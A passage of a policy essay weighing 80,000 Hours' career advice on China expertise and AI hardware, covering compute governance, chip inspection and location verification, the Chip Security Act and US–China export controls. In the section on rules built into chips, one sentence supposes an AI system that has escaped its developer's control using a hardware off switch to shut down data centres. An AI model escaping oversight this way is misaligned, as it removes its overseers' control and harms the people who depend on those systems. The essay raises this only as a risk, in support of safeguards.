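Chinese nationals face a harder version of the problem. They usually speak the best Chinese and understand the institutions best, but they can't get an American security clearance without becoming citizens, and even then close ties to China may count against them. One American law firm noticed a sharp increase in early 2025 in investigations of researchers with links to China, and since 2020 the UK has vetted Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned abruptly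 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. If that report is accurate, American employers may well become more nervous about ordinary contacts with China.

China has its own barriers. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify a Chinese citizen from some public posts, such as certain police jobs, and foreigners have little chance of getting a role involving government secrets. In 2021 China banned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, from travelling to or doing business there.

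Each government distrusts people who know the other country well, but coordination needs those people. 80,000 Hours replies that jobs focused on coordination often benefit from a mix of nationalities and rarely have formal citizenship rules. A mix of nationalities works for a research group in London, but inside government it may be better for specialists on each side to stay within their own system and get to know their counterparts through official meetings or "track-two" dialogues, in which experts talk without representing their governments.

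These barriers probably help explain why AI safety employers find it so hard to hire Mandarin speakers. Training more Mandarin speakers won't fully solve the shortage, because some of it comes from rules about who may do the work.

### What "sometimes recommended" means

80,000 Hours rates the AI path "sometimes recommended" after a shallow investigation, meaning that it will be the best option for some people if they are an especially good fit. In its 2018 guide, which is still online, 80,000 Hours rates China expertise "recommended" after a medium-depth investigation. A reader who finds the older page first gets more encouragement, based on older evidence.

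80,000 Hours has replaced most of the evidence about Chinese interest in its earlier AI review and added the warning about developers, but the rating and the label for the review's depth are the same. The new considerations may have cancelled out, or nobody may have had time to weigh them again. The review still listed Google Brain as a leading laboratory years after Google merged it into DeepMind, and its examples of growing Chinese interest end in 2025, before the two governments resumed official talks.

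A cautious rating based on little research is weak evidence that the path is worse than neighbouring paths. Specialists outside 80,000 Hours are uncertain too. After the May 2026 summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected experts' views on the "uncertain promise" of the new channels, while Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. Fudan is a state university, so its official view was likely to be positive.

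Individuals should give much more weight to their own situation than to the label. A fluent Mandarin speaker who already works in AI policy could be useful to the new dialogue within months. An English speaker who starts learning Mandarin in 2026 may not be able to read official documents with confidence until about 2030, and would be betting that the important negotiations come after that.

Todd and Tse suggested that people unsure of their interest spend a month studying in China. That was a low-risk test in 2018, but anyone who might later want a security clearance should now probably start with a short research or translation project at home.

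## AI hardware expertise: forecasting and regulating computing power

The case for expertise in AI hardware (the chips specialised for AI and the equipment that connects them) started from an inference, while the cases for security and China started from work that somebody needed done. In its 2020 list of promising careers, 80,000 Hours made what it called a "commonsense argument" for the field. If AI matters more than most technologies, the chips it depends on matter too, so people who understand them should find chances to help, even if nobody can yet say what those chances will be.

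80,000 Hours suggested that experts in AI hardware could forecast AI progress, advise governments on trade in chips and where to make them, help AI developers prove how much computing power they were using, or help safety-minded laboratories get the hardware they needed. It had found no research that set out a strategy for any of this, so readers would have to think creatively.

### Whether the argument proves too much

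A parallel argument applies to electricity, although nobody was advising longtermists to become electricians. AI can't run without electricity, so people who understand power grids should also have chances to help. The same is true of cooling systems and copper wire.

The argument needs two more premises to guide a career choice. Knowing about computing power has to give someone influence over AI, and they have to be able to use that influence for good. An engineer who makes chips 10% faster influences AI, but many people who worry about AI would prefer that the engineer had worked on something else.

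In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez, who measured AI progress at OpenAI, gave what he called a "very abstract argument" for seeking influence at a hardware company. He argued that in the worlds where AI matters a lot, hardware companies may matter a lot too, and may even earn more from AI than software companies do. Someone influential at such a company could then get it to sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away much of any enormous profit. Arden Koehler, his interviewer, pointed out that a person would probably have to do a lot to speed up chips before getting that much influence.

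The windfall clause is a weak reason to recommend hardware to many people, since working on it mostly requires being a founder or close to one. Hernandez made a stronger case for forecasting and policy. Many long-range forecasts depend on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He most wanted to hear what people who had built chips thought about its future, and he thought there weren't many such people. He hadn't yet seen anyone with that background working in policy.

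### One hundred hours of looking into it

A graduate student who worked near the field of quantum computing hardware read the 2020 list, spent about 100 hours investigating the idea, and published *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* (2021). Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had already produced detailed forecasts of the price of computing power, so the student at first suspected that another forecaster would add little, but later thought that a chip expert might notice things Cotra had missed.

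Someone forecasting hardware for two research groups replied that the shortage of expertise was worse than the student thought. Cotra's forecasts used the sale prices of chips, which leave out power, buildings and networking. The forecaster also cited an estimate that the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors had improved by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. At that rate it doubles every nine years, so a dollar would buy four times as much computing after 18 years, compared with 512 times as much if it doubled every two years.

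This is only one person's experience, but it's better evidence for the career than anything in the original argument. The forecaster was already doing the work, could point to errors that an expert might fix, and had trouble getting experts to spare the time.

If forced to choose one path, the student leaned towards hardware security, because it bears on policy and seemed less likely to speed up AI without making it safer. The student planned to graduate in 2022, spend perhaps five years in industry, and then do a "tour of duty" at a US government research agency. That would mean entering government in about 2027, which was reasonable in 2021 but looks slow if AGI might arrive by 2030. A physicist also warned that quantum computing has little in common with the technology behind other chips, and gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would run on it. Someone who already works on advanced hardware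 may therefore still lack the relevant expertise.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

By the time Erich Grunewald reviewed this career path for 80,000 Hours in 2023, its purpose was to support compute governance, the idea of influencing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power. Researchers had begun to work on this and needed people who knew how the hardware worked.

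Five months later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest statement of the idea. It compared compute with the other inputs used to build an AI model, and with the finished model, on four properties that make something easier to regulate.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
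| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a big cluster of chips fills a large building and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can keep other people from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. Algorithms are neither detectable nor excludable in these ways, and when the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, it failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is, while there is no good unit for measuring talent.

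The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, matters most for the comparison with electricity. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind.

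According to 80,000 Hours, an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, hitting each one twice to turn it into plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors then focus the light onto a silicon wafer. A machine costs about $150 million, and the technology took decades to develop, so a country that loses access to it can't replace it quickly.

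A government that wants to control advanced chips can start with three companies, whereas controlling electricity or copper would mean dealing with thousands of suppliers and billions of users. This repairs the 2020 argument by identifying a feature of hardware that most other inputs lack. But it supports a narrower conclusion, that people who understand chips can help governments make and enforce rules about AI, and it gives little reason to work at Nvidia without that aim.

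### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but spends much of its time waiting for data and manages only 40% of that. The developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion. They would need about 41 megawatts, excluding cooling, based on the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's eight-chip servers. Few organisations can buy that much hardware, and those that do have to apply for permits, negotiate with a power company and put up a large building. A regulator looking for such projects therefore has few places to check.

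The developer could also use 8,000 chips for 360 days, so a sensible rule would count operations, not chips. A more serious problem is that the number of chips needed for a given level of ability falls over time. For example, better algorithms could halve the operations needed every two years while chips double in speed.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 90 days |
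| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 500 |

Algorithms are assumed to improve slightly more slowly here than they have in practice. In 2020 Hernandez's team reported that new methods had made training 25 times more efficient since 2012. After six years the developer would need only about 60 servers, which could fit in an ordinary office building.

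Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need huge amounts of compute. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of operations used to train notable models doubled about every six months. If that continued for two years, a leading developer would use 16 times as many operations and about 257,000 of the newer chips. The best models would then be easier to spot than ever, even as more people became able to reproduce the old ones.

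Whether that is good enough depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from having the best model in the world, monitoring could work for as long as scale matters. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a virus, monitoring only gives us a few years to prepare defences. With specialised models, it may not give us even that. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and the same arithmetic gives about 32 chips.

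Developers may also learn to split training across many sites. Ten buildings with 3,200 chips each would draw about four megawatts apiece and be much harder to pick out on a satellite image. But the developer would still have to get 32,000 chips, so distributed training is a bigger problem for finding buildings than for tracking sales.

If chips improved by 8% a year instead of doubling every two years, the last row of the table would show about 2,500 chips instead of 500. A regulator deciding which clusters to watch would want forecasters to estimate which rate is more likely.

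### Checking what the chips have done

Knowing where 32,000 chips are doesn't reveal whether their owner is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out without making developers hand over their secrets. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) It works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model it is holding. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that copy.
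2. The developer keeps the copies, along with a transcript of the training: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask for the transcript behind each one. They then test whether that training would really have produced that part of the model.
4. Governments track who owns every advanced chip, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

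The pauses have to be random because someone cheating could otherwise swap in a harmless model just before each one. Inspectors have to visit because someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections, though doing so usually leaves physical damage.

They don't have to visit every chip. If a forbidden training run uses a share *q* of the chips, and each of those holds a fingerprint, then inspecting *s* chips at random catches at least one with probability

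$$1 - (1 - q)^s$$

Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end, in a world with 10 million chips like Nvidia's H100. If the run uses 1% of the chips, 230 inspections are enough. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use a larger share of the chips. Shavit expected one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year.

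| Size of training run | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, 2020) | 2.4 million | 2,430 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations (PaLM, 2022) | 299,000 | 299 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 6,020 | 6 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. So staffing isn't the obstacle for runs as large as the one in the worked example, although the figures grow in proportion to the number of chips in the world.

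The technical problems are harder. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. These chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from AI training. Inspectors would need a reliable test for forged transcripts. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without anyone noticing.

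Shavit presented all this as a list of problems for others to solve, which makes it useful to someone choosing a career. A chip designer, a cryptographer and a machine learning expert could each find a problem on it suited to their skills. 80,000 Hours offered nothing this specific in 2020.

### Rules built into the chip

Some proposals go further and have the chip enforce the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe several, and stress that they are highly speculative.

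A chip could limit how many other chips it communicates with at full speed, which would make it useless for the largest training runs without affecting smaller jobs. It could carry a digital licence that a regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Or it could start a very large job only after several parties had approved the job with their own cryptographic keys. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorised person to open.

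Rules in hardware are harder to remove than rules in software, and they stay with the chip if someone smuggles it abroad. This persistence also makes them dangerous. A hacker who found a way to trigger an off switch built into the chips could shut down data centres, and so could an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. If the designers make a mistake, it may remain until the last of the chips wears out.

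Good ideas for regulating AI chips have to come from people who understand chips well enough to attack them. A policy researcher can easily propose an expiring licence, but only a hardware security engineer can work out whether a well-funded laboratory could bypass it in a week.

### Finding smuggled chips

So far, governments have focused mostly on the simpler question of where the chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, about 14 times as many as the training run above would need. Most of the chips never pass through the United States, and each may go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the customer.

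Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces chip export controls, as extremely constrained. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments. These devices may help catch particular smugglers, but they can't show where hundreds of thousands of chips are a year after their sale.

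Researchers have proposed checking how far away a chip is by having a trusted server send it a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has stolen its signing key. A slow reply doesn't by itself prove that the chip has been smuggled, but it can help investigators decide which chips to check.

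IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that companies could verify chips' locations fairly cheaply with software alone, and recommended combining this with a central register of chips. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that location verification has since been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100.

The most thorough comparison comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to use. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software were not secure enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than signal timing. They still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and warned that signal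 timing has serious limitations.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is the politician who has done most of the technical work on this. He used to be a particle physicist and has designed several computer chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The second measure would have put the expiring licence into practice.

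That May, he and seven others introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as Nvidia, before exporting a chip, to include a way to verify its location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill dropped the off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that the bill's wording rules out any requirement for a kill switch or backdoor.

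In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip companies' lobby group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip was in.

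If Foster's account is right, it is a good example of how hardware knowledge can help in government. A legislator who had never designed a chip would have found it much harder to get that answer or to know whether to believe the lobbyists.

Critics also doubt that the checks would achieve much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Act would therefore cover at most the last step of Shavit's scheme, helping governments know who has the chips but not what anyone does with them. Its value also depends on which chips remain restricted. For example, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the US decision to sell China the H200 helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short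 term.

The details of a regulation may matter as much as the principle. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March includes "periodic" inspection among the permitted methods. Periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner might know when to move the chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, since Shavit's calculation also works only if inspectors choose chips unpredictably.

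In mid-November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December. If the Act becomes law with its March wording, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips.

### Faster chips, surveillance and salaries

Koehler's worry about speeding up AI applies mainly to the years that people spend in industry. Hernandez replied that the same argument would count against most AI research, which is true but doesn't show that either kind of work is harmless. A better reply is that one engineer usually makes little difference. If 10,000 engineers contribute equally to doubling the speed of chips every two years, one more brings the next doubling forward by less than two hours. But the people who rise high enough to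 influence a chip company tend to have contributed much more than average. Faster chips also make monitoring harder, as the table of chip numbers shows, so an engineer who spends ten years on them before moving into compute governance may have added to the problem they are now trying to solve. Hardware security and policy research avoid most of these risks.

Monitoring could also reveal what people do with their computers. Cloud companies rent the same machines to many customers, and a regulator's files on the largest AI projects would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and consumer devices, and inspectors in Shavit's proposal would see fingerprints of models instead of the models themselves. These measures should protect ordinary people fairly well for now, but less well if the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, because a regulator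 would then have to choose between watching smaller users and missing some dangerous models.

Concentration of power is a harder problem. Whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has enormous influence, and a later government may use that power for purposes the system's designers never intended. Requiring several parties to agree makes abuse by any one of them less likely, but gives each a veto over the technology. It seems wise to begin with measures that are easy to undo, such as a register of chips, because a lock built into the hardware will remain after the officials who asked for it have left office.

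Finally, people who go into industry to learn may never leave. 80,000 Hours warns that well-paid jobs at chip companies can become more attractive than policy or research jobs that would do more good. It suggests saving more than usual, donating everything above a set income, and staying close to people with similar values. The student's idea of a fixed tour of duty may work better, since people would spend only a few years on a government salary. Experts can also advise researchers while keeping their jobs, which would have helped the forecaster who couldn't get enough of their time. But an Nvidia engineer has limited freedom to advise Congress on a bill that Nvidia's lobby group opposes.

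### How the advice has aged

Between 2020 and 2023, 80,000 Hours expanded its advice from four tentative examples to a list of research topics, employers and useful specialisms, including chip design, hardware security, cryptography and semiconductor supply chains. It advised people who already had expertise to consider policy fellowships and research posts, sometimes senior ones. It advised graduates in a relevant subject to get experience first, ideally at a company like Nvidia. It was unsure whether hardware was the best focus for people with neither expertise nor a relevant degree.

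The field then had a few dozen people at most, and Grunewald found some topics on which nobody working to reduce existential risk was an expert. He didn't know whether the field needed many more people or only a few. It wasn't yet clear to him that governments would want to hire hardware experts directly.

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce Department officials to decide which security mechanisms are reliable, while companies that don't want any mechanisms would be telling them what is feasible. Someone who has worked on chip security for ten years could be useful to those officials immediately.

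The same timetable is discouraging for beginners. Researchers told Grunewald in 2023 that the need for hardware expertise was strong, but they were less sure it would still exist in five years, which is before today's new engineering students graduate.

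## Where the three recommendations conflict and where they meet

A chip security engineer who follows 80,000 Hours' advice could work at the Commerce Department on keeping advanced chips away from China, or join a research group and design inspections that China might one day accept. The first job serves a strategy of denial, which means keeping advanced AI from rivals by guarding the models and restricting chip exports. The second serves coordination, which means agreeing with rivals on limits that bind everyone. Specialists in information security, China or AI hardware can serve either strategy.

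| | Denial | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information security | Stop rivals from stealing model weights | Let inspectors check AI systems without learning their secrets |
| AI hardware | Write and enforce export controls | Count chips and check what they have done |
| China expertise | Judge whether controls work and how Chinese companies get round them | Negotiate, translate and explain each side to the other |

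80,000 Hours recommends all three paths, but in practice security work tends to focus on denying access, China work on coordination, and hardware work on some of both. In its hardware review, 80,000 Hours suggests research on limiting compute to "responsible and regulable actors", but warns that restricting access could raise geopolitical tensions or concentrate power. In its China review, it worries that countries competing for speed will cut corners on safety.

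An adviser who doesn't know which strategy will work has good reason to send people into both. But the strategies can undermine each other, because an export rule can undo a year of diplomacy, and diplomats can give up the rule in a negotiation.

### Four years of chip controls

The clearest case is the chip controls the United States introduced in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives their purpose as restricting China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reports that officials described a new approach, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

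The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so the company soon made versions it could still sell in China, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the bureau closed this gap in 2023, partly by counting a chip's total processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them.

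| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them | Tighter |
| 2023 | New performance measures catch Nvidia's modified chips | Tighter |
| 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more Chinese organisations listed | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Tighter |
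| Later in 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds that rule and approves the H20 for sale | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips remotely | Tighter |

The government also began to take a share of the proceeds. It approved H20 sales in return for 15%, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow H200 sales for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

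The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen its remote users, and a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. China could therefore get no more than a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip.

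The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that this could still mean the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories could provide. Hardly any of those chips have been sold. A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family in the third quarter but has since stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, less than 4% of the CNAS figure.

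American officials don't seem to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne).

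A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still pay to use one in a data centre abroad. The newest rule restricts this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Morrison Foerster client alert, explains that data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

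That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury has also publicly represented the US in the AI dialogue with China, so one department is now pursuing both strategies, as 80,000 Hours does.

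### The think tanks disagree

80,000 Hours names CNAS, whose AI work Open Philanthropy has funded, and CSIS as places where a hardware specialist might work. A recruit could argue for opposite policies at each. CNAS presented the H200 sales as a significant boost to Chinese AI. A November 2024 CSIS study, quoted by the Asia Society, concluded that export controls risked "accelerating China's relative technological gains" while costing American companies market share. The Asia Society also quotes a New York Federal Reserve study that found that controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect.

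Part of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. Critics say the controls push Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. But the Congressional Research Service points out that in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, China adopted a plan to lead every part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls can't have created that ambition, though they may well have made it more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

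Some people want to sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology, while others think the sales fill a gap that Chinese factories can't yet fill. When the United States offered the H200, a fairly strong chip, China mostly didn't want it. Beijing had already raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. This suggests that selling chips will no longer create much dependence, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never stopped selling them.

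### China's controls on AI exports

China has also begun to withhold technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list.

Chinese companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents designed for national defence. They might need permission to export models with 2 trillion or more parameters or certain world-leading abilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size.

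The controls would have large exemptions. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, and technology already public would not be covered, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, and says the measures should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

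Longtermists who worry about openly released models might welcome some of this. If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model that could help terrorists, everyone would be a little safer without any negotiation. The United States did something similar in June 2026, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, though it later lifted the restriction. But neither government consulted the other first, and each has reason to suspect that the other talks about safety to hide a pursuit of economic advantage.

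### Whether denial makes an agreement less likely

The argument against denial is that it makes a race more likely. If China believes the United States wants to keep it permanently behind, it will spend more on catching up and take more risks to do so. It will also doubt any American proposal for limits, since a country that says it wants the largest possible lead has an obvious motive to slow its rival down.

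Supporters of denial reply that a country with a secure lead has time to stop and test its models. They also think denial gives China a reason to negotiate, because a government that expects to lose a race should want to end it.

Invented numbers help separate these claims. Suppose that being first to very powerful AI is worth 100 to a country. A race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and an agreement cuts that chance to 5%. If the race is even, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 to each country. An agreement that splits the benefits equally is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 to each.

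Now suppose controls give the United States an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 64 to the United States and 16 to China. The United States would reject an equal split, but both countries would gain from an agreement worth 70 to the United States and 25 to China. Suppose also that a country gets nothing if it keeps its word and the other cheats. It should then sign only if the probability it assigns to the other complying is at least the value of racing divided by the value of the agreement.

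| | Even race | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of racing (US, China) | 40, 40 | 64, 16 |
| Value of an agreement (US, China) | 47.5, 47.5 | 70, 25 |
| Confidence the US needs in China | 84% | 91% |
| Confidence China needs in the US | 84% | 64% |

So a lead gives the weaker side a reason to sign but takes one away from the stronger side. Controls make China more willing to sign only if they reduce the trust it needs by more than they reduce the trust it has. They also make the Americans harder to satisfy, so a policy of denial followed by negotiation requires better inspections than negotiating as equals.

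The value of controls also depends on when the crucial decisions are made. Suppose the United States would stay six months ahead of China without controls. With them, it would start 15 months ahead but lose three months of that lead every year as China builds its own chip industry. The controls would then help for three years and do harm afterwards. Someone who expects the crucial decisions by 2028 should therefore favor new controls more than someone who expects them in 2040, even if they agree about everything else.

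The case for denying China access to chips would be stronger with evidence that Chinese developers stayed behind for lack of chips, that American companies spent the extra months on safety, and that Beijing offered limits on AI in return for access. It would be weaker if export controls had made Chinese chip production grow faster, or if Beijing had walked out of talks after new controls.

The record so far is mixed. According to Reuters' account of the Chinese draft, carried by AsiaOne, the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips get past the controls, which makes their effect harder to measure and makes them a poor test of what strict controls would do. Anthropic's eight-week delay of Mythos is one encouraging example of how extra time can be used, but nobody has shown that the company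 would have released it sooner with a Chinese rival closer behind.

The chip controls have so far not ended the talks, as some feared they would. The two governments set up their AI dialogue and incident channel in 2026 while the controls were in force, and Xi asked for more coordination on the day the remote-access rule began. This may not last, since analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, count the new chip controls among the things that could test a fragile détente.

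Controls have also given governments leverage in negotiations, though so far they have mostly used it on trade. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Some former officials objected to trading national security measures for commercial concessions. A longtermist might add that once negotiators have given up a control in exchange for magnets, they can't offer it in exchange for limits on AI.

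### Criticism of the funder's network

Some of the people who argued for chip controls were close to those who wrote them. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and a senior fellow, Tarun Chhabra, joined the Biden White House in 2021, before the October 2022 rules.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing and favoured licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to those companies through Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board and is married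 to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In December Politico reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny, had helped prepare Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions and its fellows work for the offices that host them. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Both answers may be true and still miss part of the complaint, because a funder can influence conclusions without dictating them, by choosing who gets the time to do the work.

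Industry and officials later joined the criticism. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the Biden administration had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule in secret. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing policies on which Anthropic and the Trump administration agreed. Nvidia was not a neutral critic, because it had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake, but its complaint about secrecy may still be correct.

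Placing sympathetic experts in government is a normal way to influence policy, and chip companies also spend plenty of money on influence. The more serious worry is that the advice may be poor. If one funder supports the researchers who propose a rule, the fellows who brief Congress on it and the organisation that recommends the career, they can all repeat the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation that they are right.

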